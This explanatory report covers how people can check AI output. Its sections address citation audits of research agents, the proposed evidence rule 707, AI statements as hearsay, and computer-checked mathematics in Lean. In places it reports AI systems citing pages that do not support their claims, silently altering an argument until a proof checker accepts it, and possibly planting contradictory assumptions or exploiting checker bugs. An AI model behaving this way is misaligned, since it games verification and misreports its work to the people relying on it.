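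In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC tested 14 newer models as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with links. They gave the models 130 research questions and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows six of the models. Its last column, calculated from the others, gives the highest possible likelihood ratio for an on-topic page as evidence that the page supports the claim.

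| Model | Link worked | Page on topic | Page supported the claim | Likelihood ratio of an on-topic page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 1.3 |

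All of GPT-5.4's links worked, so checking whether a link worked could not distinguish its supported claims from its unsupported ones. Glancing at the page to confirm it was on topic helped only slightly more. Newer models were not reliably better, since Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. They suggest that the models become worse at matching claims to their source pages as they gather more material, though they did not test this directly. The links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader would have had no warning that more of the claims were unsupported.

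Onweller and colleagues' last measure, which they call factual accuracy, tests whether the linked page supports a claim, so a true claim fails if the link goes to the wrong page, and a false claim passes if the page makes the same mistake. Their method may also be too harsh, because they applied a citation at the end of a passage to every preceding sentence without its own citation, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover. An LLM judged the results after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand.

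Other audits have produced quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes one audit in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. A single rate for "AI citations" would face the generality problem, because the result depends on the questions, the length of the report and how strictly the auditor judges the citations.

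Sometimes the support exists but the citation points elsewhere. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traced 14% to 53% of claims by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to pages that the systems had found but not cited. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports a possible reason, which Van Dort and Heuss (2026) found inside one model that searches before it answers. The model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the passage was the source of the statement.

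### Software that checks citations

Automated checkers could make verifying citations less work. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes an AI auditor that compares citations in a draft paper with the works they refer to. Its developers redirected some citations to the wrong paper. Across three runs, the auditor caught every redirected citation and raised no false alarms on the unaltered ones. Because the developers planted the errors and tested their own tool, the result may overstate its accuracy.

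When fabrication is rare, even an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a checker flags 99% of papers with a fabricated reference and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among the 4,841 NeurIPS papers, it would flag about 52 of the 53 known to contain a fabricated reference and about 239 others, so only 18% of the flagged papers would contain one. The AI conference ICLR ran an automated checker on its 2026 submissions and, as *HALLMARK* notes, reported a significant rate of false positives. ICLR rejected papers only after confirming that they contained invented references. A person can look up a flagged reference in a few minutes. Deciding whether a real source supports a claim takes longer, and a checker that only tests whether references exist leaves that work to the reader.

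## Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707: AI output as proof in court

Factual evidence is harder to check than a citation, because a court usually can't repeat the analysis behind it. American courts therefore screen expert opinion before a jury hears it, but AI output can sometimes reach a jury without that screening. Proposed Rule 707 is meant to prevent this.

The screening dates from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed an anti-nausea drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court held that trial judges must make sure scientific testimony is reliable as well as relevant. It suggested that they consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs and whether scientists in the field accept it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the side that calls an expert to show that the testimony will probably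 help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

Suppose the pharmacist's patient takes both drugs, suffers kidney failure and sues. A doctor who testifies that the combination caused it must pass the Rule 702 test. The patient's lawyer might instead have an assistant type the medical record into an AI system and offer the jury a printout of its conclusion that the drugs were the cause. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts federal evidence rules, discusses this possibility in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Rule 702 applies when an expert uses AI to reach a conclusion, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers the output by itself or through a witness who merely "pressed the button".

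Other rules do little to ensure that AI output is accurate. Under Rule 902(13), a party can certify that a computer record is authentic, but an authentic record can still be wrong. Rule 901 does refer to a process that "produces an accurate result", but the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it does.

The other side also can't cross-examine a program as it could the doctor. Experiments would be more informative than typing follow-up questions into a chatbot. Steven Schwartz tried such questions in *Mata*, and ChatGPT's replies affirmed that cases it had fabricated were real. If someone deletes one of the drugs from the record and the system's output still lists the combination as the cause, the jury has good reason to doubt that output. To run such a test, the other side needs access to the same version of the system.

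### From publication to postponement

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek public comment on Rule 707, and the text came out that August. Under the proposed rule, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if the same evidence would count as expert testimony from a human witness. The text exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

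The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments, according to its May agenda (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Of the 59 that arrived by the February deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, prepared three revisions. The strictest required an expert to testify at trial, so that the jury would always hear from someone the other side could question. The second required an expert only to establish reliability, and the third, the most flexible, did the same but allowed exceptions. Members preferred the third version, but on 7 May 2026 they decided not to publish it yet and to have technology specialists and trial lawyers examine it in the autumn.

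### What the redraft requires

The redraft sets out the four requirements itself instead of referring readers to Rule 702. The table applies them to the patient's lawsuit.

| The output must | What the patient's lawyer might have to show |
|---|---|
| Help the jury | Jurors can't easily work out for themselves what caused the kidney failure |
| Rest on sufficient facts or data | The record included kidney tests from before the prescription, and the system's data cover similar patients |
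| Come from reliable principles and methods | The system identifies the right cause in settled cases of this kind |
| Reflect a reliable application of those methods | The assistant entered the right doses and asked a question of the kind the system was tested on |

The lawyer must show that each requirement is more likely met than not. Under the threshold formula, this 50% standard treats wrongly admitting unreliable evidence and wrongly excluding reliable evidence as equally bad. The standard applies to the grounds for the output, not to its conclusion, so a judge could admit the printout and still think the drugs were probably harmless.

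Under a draft note to the rule, judges should usually consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether the tests resembled the case, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. They should also consider whether independent evaluators have examined the system, and whether the other side has access to it and has received enough information about how it works. The FDA recommends that developers disclose similar information to clinicians. An opponent in court has a strong motive to search the disclosures for faults, but a busy pharmacist may never open them.

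The next clause ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. "In exceptional circumstances", a judge may accept other proof for every requirement except helpfulness. The draft doesn't define these circumstances. The note's examples of other proof are convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, assumed that the expert could sometimes provide a written statement instead of testifying.

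An expert could therefore satisfy the judge and never appear before the jury. The note acknowledges that this may make it harder for jurors to judge how much weight the output deserves. It suggests that the judge tell them machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. This warning may not help much, since doctors in the Lahore trial showed automation bias even after training on AI.

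A party must also give its opponent reasonable notice, so that the opponent has a fair chance to respond. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not realise before trial that an expert will be needed. Another clause exempts facts that courts can accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps. The Justice Department objected that judges would apply this exemption too subjectively to protect established technologies.

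The proposed rule takes its definition of AI from a 2020 statute. The definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" to meet objectives set by people. It replaced the term "machine-generated", which most commenters considered too broad. The new wording is also broad, and arguably covers a spreadsheet that forecasts next year's sales from last year's.

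The main limit on the rule's scope is that it covers only output that would be expert testimony if a person gave it. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, illustrated this limit with Cellebrite, software that investigators use to extract data from phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert. But if an AI tool then searches those contents for patterns and infers relationships between people, it is doing an analyst's work, and the rule should apply.

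### Whether validation tests can replace an expert

A reliabilist would regard validation tests as the main evidence and expert testimony as secondary, because an expert can explain how a neural network learns without knowing how often a particular one is wrong. The draft note partly accepts this view. Under the note, judges should usually find that a system's reliability has not been shown if nobody can explain how it reached its result. But the party offering the evidence may overcome this problem with both expert testimony on how the system was trained and validation studies showing a low error rate.

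Some commenters suggested that AI might eventually become "self-validating", which would make a requirement for experts outdated. If this means using a system's own output to show that its results are reliable, the suggestion repeats Roxanne's mistake of checking her fuel gauge against its own readings.

Even when a program has tested well, a court may need help interpreting its output. Imagine a face-recognition program that recognises the right person 99% of the time and wrongly matches an innocent person once in 10,000 comparisons. A match has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900. Suppose the police already have a suspect, and other evidence makes it 50% likely that the suspect is the person on a security video. A match would raise that probability to about 99.99%.

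Now suppose the police have no suspect and compare the video with a million photographs, one of which shows the culprit. The program will produce about 100 false matches and probably one true one. Without other evidence, each match has only about a 1% chance of being right. The program has the same error rate in both cases, so a lawyer could truthfully call that rate low in either.

This favours calling an expert in most cases, but not necessarily one who knows the program's inner workings. The court needs someone who can say whether the tests match the way the police used the program, and a statistician who has never seen its code could do that. If both sides accept the tests and agree that they fit the case, a written validation report might be enough. The redraft allows for this in "exceptional" circumstances, although that label may become hard to defend if independent testing becomes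 routine.

### Whether courts need the rule

According to Furman, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Owens told the committee that federal defenders are seeing this too. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often functions like expert testimony.

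The Justice Department opposed the rule. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that the problem had not yet appeared in court, and that judges could already require experts under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how parties present evidence. In a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the department wrote that the rule "would serve little purpose". Other opponents also thought it premature.

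A shortage of reported cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare. If an officer reports a program's conclusion, the defence doesn't object and the judge admits it, there may be no written ruling to find. Law360 reports that litigators warn that judges are already accepting AI evidence at face value. If they are, there would be few rulings even if the practice were common.

Prosecutors and defense lawyers both have a stake in the proposed rule, because prosecutors would have to prove that their tools are reliable and defense lawyers would gain a new way to challenge them. Researchers could get better evidence by randomly sampling trial transcripts and counting how often a witness without relevant expertise presented a program's conclusions.

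The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) objects that the published text would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. Lawyers who would otherwise have hired an expert might read a rule on AI evidence offered without an expert as permission not to hire one. The redraft reduces this risk by normally requiring an expert, but its exception leaves some risk.

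Critics also opposed borrowing from Rule 702. In testimony submitted to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules for its first hearing, one witness argued that a rule written for human experts fits models and algorithms badly, and that the new rule should be "custom-made for its purpose". Capra replied that separate standards would cause trouble when an expert relies on AI, because the testimony would have to satisfy two tests. His objection is a good one, and the note already adds questions specific to machines, such as whether anyone can reproduce the output.

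The committee planned an October 2026 symposium to work through these disputes. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by LCJ, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, describes the symposium's purpose as deciding whether the rule is necessary and, if so, how to make it workable. The event also covered deepfakes, a separate problem of authenticity for which the committee has drafted a different rule. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* dates the committee's meeting to 15 October. The parent committee, which must approve any draft before publication, next meets on 5 January 2027.

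Rule 707 remains a draft, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. After the May decision, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version, even if revived, could take effect for more than three years. The systems that prompted the rule will probably be obsolete by then, which is a reason to write it around evidence of reliability instead of any particular technology.

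### Treating AI statements as hearsay

The evidence scholar Jeffrey Bellin (2026) instead proposes treating AI statements as hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that its content is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, largely because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. Under the current federal rules, only a person can make a "statement", so a program's output usually isn't hearsay.

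Furman's report gives a different reason for thinking that the hearsay rule doesn't apply. Cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But courts exclude human hearsay because the opposing party can't cross-examine the person who made the statement, so the same fact could equally support excluding AI statements.

Suppose a police officer testifies that a chatbot, given the case file, named the defendant. Under the redraft of Rule 707, the judge would first have to decide whether the accusation would be expert testimony if a person made it. An experienced detective's analysis of the file might be. But if the chatbot only read witness statements and guessed who did it, as anyone could, the prosecutor could argue that Rule 707 doesn't apply. The judge would then need another ground for excluding the accusation, such as its tendency to mislead the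 jury.

If Rule 707 did apply, the prosecutor would need an expert, or exceptional proof, to show that the chatbot reliably identifies culprits from case files. That would require tests on many solved cases whose outcomes the chatbot could not have learned in training. The accusation would almost certainly fail, but perhaps only after a hearing at which a defendant with little money would struggle to contest it.

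Under Bellin's approach, the judge would exclude the chatbot's statement unless an exception applies, because the chatbot produced it outside court and the prosecutor is offering it to prove who committed the crime. The judge would not need to hear about training data or error rates.

| Evidence offered | Redraft of Rule 707 | Hearsay rule extended to AI |
|---|---|---|
| An officer repeats a chatbot's accusation | May not apply; if it does, the accusation almost certainly fails | Excluded |
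| An officer reports a face-recognition match | Admissible if an expert or, exceptionally, other proof shows that it is reliable | Excluded unless an exception applies |
| A trained examiner relies on a program's result | Does not apply, because Rule 702 already does | The examiner may rely on it if experts in the field reasonably would |

The hearsay approach is simple, but it could exclude strong evidence. A flat exclusion would keep out a face-recognition match from a well-tested program along with a chatbot's guess. Judges could admit the match under the existing exception for hearsay with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, but they would then have to assess the program's reliability after all. Experts could also still use such programs, because Rule 703 lets them rely on hearsay that others in their field would reasonably rely on. In practice, parties would present most AI evidence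 through a human expert whom the other side can question.

It also suits the officer's case better because jurors may count the chatbot as another witness, even though its accusation may add nothing to what they already know. The chatbot read the same file from which the prosecutor will draw the evidence at trial. Goldman's example of a guru and a follower raises the same problem, with the case file here in the guru's place and the chatbot in the follower's.

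### Experts who use AI themselves

A human expert witness may rely on an AI that nobody has examined. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York court decision in a family trust dispute, a financial damages expert had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to cross-check his calculations. He could not recall what he had typed, say what sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked.

The judge asked Copilot to value a $250,000 investment in one of the funds and repeated the question on other court computers. The three answers ranged from about $948,000 to about $951,000, a difference of about 0.3% that would hardly have changed the damages. The more serious problem was that the expert had kept no record of his question, so nobody could check the calculation that was supposed to confirm his own. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, so that the court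 can hold a hearing on whether to admit it.

In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, has recommended that experts disclose their use of AI. This is compatible with Florida's ban on requirements to disclose AI use in court filings, because anyone can look up a case cited in a filing, while an expert's opinion depends partly on judgment that outsiders can't check. The other side needs to know which parts of the opinion came from a model so it can ask about them.

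Disclosure would be most useful if it included the expert's questions, the system's answers and the system's version. A bare statement that the expert "used AI" would not have helped anyone check the Copilot calculation. It could also lead jurors to discount a sound opinion because the expert had used a chatbot to tidy the prose.

### Judges who ask models what words mean

Judges themselves have begun to consult LLMs. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a federal appeals court considered whether an insurance policy for landscaping covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether that was "landscaping", and the answer was yes. The court decided the case on another basis, but Newsom wrote separately to suggest that LLMs could help judges find the ordinary meaning of words because they are trained on so much everyday language.

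In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein argue that models are not yet fit for this work. They identify two gaps that supporters would have to close. One is the reliability gap, which concerns whether the method gives consistent, reproducible answers. They find that supporters' published results are brittle and often arbitrary.

Inconsistency matters in law because courts are supposed to treat like cases alike. Suppose a model calls the trampoline "landscaping" in 70% of attempts. Two judges who each ask once would get different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If each asked 100 times and followed the majority, they would almost always agree. But the majority might change if they reworded the question or the developer updated the model.

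Even consistent answers would leave what Grimmelmann and colleagues call the epistemic gap between what the method measures and what its supporters claim it measures. If a model answered yes every time, that would establish how the model answers, but not how people who buy insurance use the word "landscaping". A model's answers don't simply reflect how its training text used a word, because developers later adjust the model to give answers that people approve of. This weakens the argument supporters make from the quantity of training text. The persuasion experiments also give good reason not to treat the persuasiveness of the answers as evidence, though supporters cite it.

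Researchers could test part of the epistemic gap by asking several hundred policyholders about the trampoline, doing the same for many other disputed words, and comparing the results with a model's answers. Close agreement on words for which the model had no survey data would be evidence that its answers reflect ordinary usage. A judge would still have to decide whether ordinary usage settles the dispute, because the parties to a contract may have meant something more specific.

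Rule 707 would not cover a judge's own use of a model to interpret a contract or statute, because the rule governs evidence that the parties offer and interpretation is usually the judge's task. The parties may learn about the model's answer only when they read the decision. Newsom published his exchanges with the chatbots alongside his opinion, so readers could examine them, but by then it was too late for the parties to respond. A judge who wants to consult a model could send both sides the questions and answers before ruling and give them a chance to show that different wording produces a different result.

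## Computer-checked mathematics: proof that does not depend on persuasion

A court that receives AI output has to ask how the system works and how often it errs, but in mathematics people can sometimes check an answer without knowing either. Suppose a chatbot says that 8,051 is not a prime number because it equals 83 × 97. One multiplication proves this, even if the factors came from a dishonest source or a lucky guess. A polished explanation of number theory would not make the proof any stronger.

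Computer scientists call a pair of factors like this a certificate, data that makes a claim easy to check even if the data was hard to find. Someone who tried the primes in order would need 23 divisions to reach 83, but anyone who has the factors can check them with one multiplication.

Some claims have no certificate this short. The obvious way to show that 8,053 is prime is to divide it by all 24 primes up to 89 and get a remainder each time. One example is enough to show that something exists, but a claim that something never happens usually needs a proof, which people then have to check.

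### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, concerns rules that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. From a rule's rates of change, mathematicians calculate a quantity called the Jacobian determinant. If this determinant is never zero, the rule never sends two very close points to the same place. The conjecture held that if the determinant is a constant other than zero, the rule never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are.

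In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Fable 5. He did so in a casual post on X, according to Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx*. The mathematician Terence Tao sets out the rule in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It turns x, y and z into three new numbers:

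A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the rule sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, C is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. A reader can check the other values by hand. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though Tao notes that the two-dimensional case is still open.

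Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find this rule. A typical rule of this size has a determinant with more than a thousand terms that vary from point to point, and in this rule they all cancel. Tao's post gives the number of these terms as 1,299, but the formula printed beside it yields 1,329. The mistake doesn't affect the counterexample, which can be checked without that number.

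### How a proof assistant works

Most theorems have no certificate that fits on a page. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use programs called proof assistants. The most popular is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. An author writes the statement of a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. Other parts of the software help fill in the steps, but a small program called the kernel checks every step before Lean accepts the theorem.

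An old false proof that 2 = 1 shows the difference computer checking makes. Suppose that a = b. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling (a − b) leaves a + b = b, so 2b = b and 2 = 1. Every line reads like ordinary algebra, but a − b is zero, and cancelling a factor of zero is invalid. Lean's cancellation rule requires a proof that the factor isn't zero. No such proof exists here, so the argument fails at that step.

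As recently as 2025, people judged most AI mathematics by reading it. That July, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported that experimental models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, and human markers had to read them all. That is feasible for six short problems, but in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, only some of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London reports in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

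### The theorems of 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which Wiles spent about a year repairing. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude agents did the work with only occasional high-level instructions from one researcher.

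Two months later, Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them, as it describes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Anthropic gave these agents a head start of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 proved results from the earlier work.

In October the company Axiom Math published a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says the original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages, written by about 100 mathematicians. The table compares these projects with the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about sphere packing that people formalised by hand.

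| Theorem | Who wrote the formal proof | Lines of code | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | People | 500,000 | About 20 years of work |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | Dozens of agents | 13 million | 11 days |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, November 2026 | 1,000 agents | About 1.9 million | 28.7 hours |
| Classification of finite simple groups, October 2026 | Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff | 43.1 million | 24 days |

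Axiom's project exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints in tables, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) reports in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong, although the theorem mathematicians had relied on is true. According to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Axiom's formal proof proves the theorem in a different way.

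AI systems also produced new theorems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and according to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians had long wondered whether a tiny part of the fluid could begin to flow infinitely fast. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof, with a Lean version, that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof, also with a computer-checkable version, that it can happen without an outside force. Tao described the proof that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. Alpöge also published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

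### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they intend. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but applies to all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it, so anyone trying to prove it would soon notice the mistake.

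A statement that claims too little is more dangerous because it is easier to prove. In the extreme case, contradictory assumptions make a theorem empty:

```
theorem nothing (n : Nat) (h1 : n > 5) (h2 : n < 3) : 1 = 2 := by omega
```

In words, if a whole number is greater than 5 and less than 3, then 1 equals 2. The `omega` tool finds the contradiction between the two assumptions. Lean correctly accepts the theorem, because no number meets both conditions. It is likewise true but useless that every patient who is both over 65 and under 40 can safely take a given pair of drugs.

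In a large project, the conflicting assumptions may be thousands of lines apart. The Lean user Rute (2025) warned that an AI system could make a proof look believable simply by placing inconsistent variables before the theorem, though such cases had been rare. One safeguard is to require a second proof, showing that at least one object satisfies all the assumptions, which nobody could supply for the theorem above.

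Definitions can also be wrong. Buzzard estimates that the definitions behind Axiom's statement take up about 5,600 lines, and he has not met anyone who claims to have checked carefully that they describe the right groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false. If a definition on the list described the wrong group, the real one would be missing and the proof should fail. But the proof is not evidence against a definition so broad that it lets in extra groups, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

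Sometimes the Lean code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper's title. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that it did.

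A correct formal proof doesn't guarantee that the prose proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean can change the argument, without reporting it, until the kernel accepts the translation. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a method from the written paper can't rely on the Lean proof to show that the method works.

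Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can translate every text faithfully. A person can still read one formal statement and decide whether it matches the intended meaning.

### Added axioms and faulty checkers

An axiom is an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone could add Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, and Anthropic reports that its proof of Fermat uses only the three standard ones. Software also confirmed that the proof's statement of the theorem matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Rute does not rule out extra axioms, which might stand in for earlier results that are too hard to formalise, but thinks each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

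The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated the danger with a spoof, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which describes a bug in how Lean cut up strings of text. Given a very large position in a string, Lean's logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled program returned the whole string. If both results are treated as true, an empty string equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's theorem. Lean displayed its usual blue ticks, but a reader who ran the command that lists a proof's axioms would have noticed a fourth axiom, which made Lean accept the compiled program's results.

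The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The false proof exploited a missing check in the kernel, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). It also passed nanoda, a separately written checker, because the version used had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers published a fix within an hour of the report.

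Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that extra checkers are worth much, and knows of no case in which one caught a false theorem that the main kernel had accepted. De Moura replies that the Collatz proof needed different bugs in the kernel and in nanoda, and nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported the kernel's. Checkers, like expert witnesses, add support only if they don't make the same mistakes. The real weakness was therefore in a third checker, lean4lean, which had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

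Lean now comes with four additional checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. That proof assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent and relies on the official kernel, which checked it, but other checkers can repeat the check. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, mathematicians checked it with con-leche. Breitner, who supervised the checker's development, has not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to (2026, *Riemann con leche*).

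A pass from a checker with occasional bugs is still much better evidence than fluent prose. Suppose that only one in 1,000 proofs of a famous conjecture is right, and that the checks pass every right proof and one in a million wrong ones. A pass raises the odds that a proof is right from about 1:1,000 to about 1,000:1, or 99.9%. But if 1% of formal statements don't match the intended theorem, a reader should be only about 99% confident that the proof supports that theorem. Most of the remaining doubt then concerns the statement, so reading it is a better use of time than running another checker.

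### Certainty without understanding

Reading Anthropic's September proof at one line a second would take 150 days without a break. When Buzzard tried to run it, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. People can inspect any step they choose but not all of them, so mathematicians who believe the theorem because of this proof are relying on the kernel's track record and design, which would satisfy a reliabilist.

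Many mathematicians want more from a proof than a guarantee that the result is true. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat project, though it shows what formalisation can now do. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) reports that, a few days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao described how a company might run a vast automated search in private and solve a famous problem while adding almost nothing to the field.

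The objection is right that a proof differs from an explanation, but a proof can lead to one. The day after Alpöge's announcement, Tao explained why the Jacobian counterexample sends three points to the same place. Its rule is a disguised form of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways. Tao still had no satisfying geometric reason for one later step, which he could confirm only by calculation. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain which terms appear in the formula but not why they have those coefficients.

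People can rely on the counterexample without such explanations, but the explanations matter for discovering what else is true and for noticing when a formal statement is wrong. For example, if nobody understands the definitions behind a classification of groups, nobody can tell whether the computer has checked the right theorem.

### Software, medicine and policy

The method works wherever someone can state precisely what would make an answer correct, which is often possible for software. For example, the makers of a dose calculator could prove that it never recommends more than the limit in its table, whatever weight and kidney test result a pharmacist enters. Ordinary testing covers only the cases someone thought to try. Bugs elsewhere, such as in the compiler, can still make a proven program misbehave. To guard against a faulty compiler, con-leche's developers had AI translate it into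 another programming language, then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

A proof about the calculator would not show that the limits in its table are safe or that the pharmacist typed the right weight, because those are facts about drugs and patients and don't follow from definitions. The same is true of theorems about nature. The Navier–Stokes results prove that the equations allow infinite speeds, but water consists of molecules, which cannot move infinitely fast. The results therefore show a limit of the equations as a description of fluids.

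Diagnosis rarely allows this kind of proof. A programmer could state as an axiom that patients with certain findings have a certain disease, and the kernel would then confirm that a patient with those findings has it. All the medical uncertainty would be in the axiom, which only studies of patients can support. Likewise, a formal proof could establish that a government's computer system applies welfare penalties exactly as the written rules require, but not that the recorded facts about each person are true or that the rules are fair.

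## Proposed general standards for relying on AI output

Government offices rarely have a formal proof that their software applies the rules correctly, so officials need some other justification for acting on a model's advice. Researchers have proposed several general standards for relying on AI output, which are easiest to compare when applied to a single decision.

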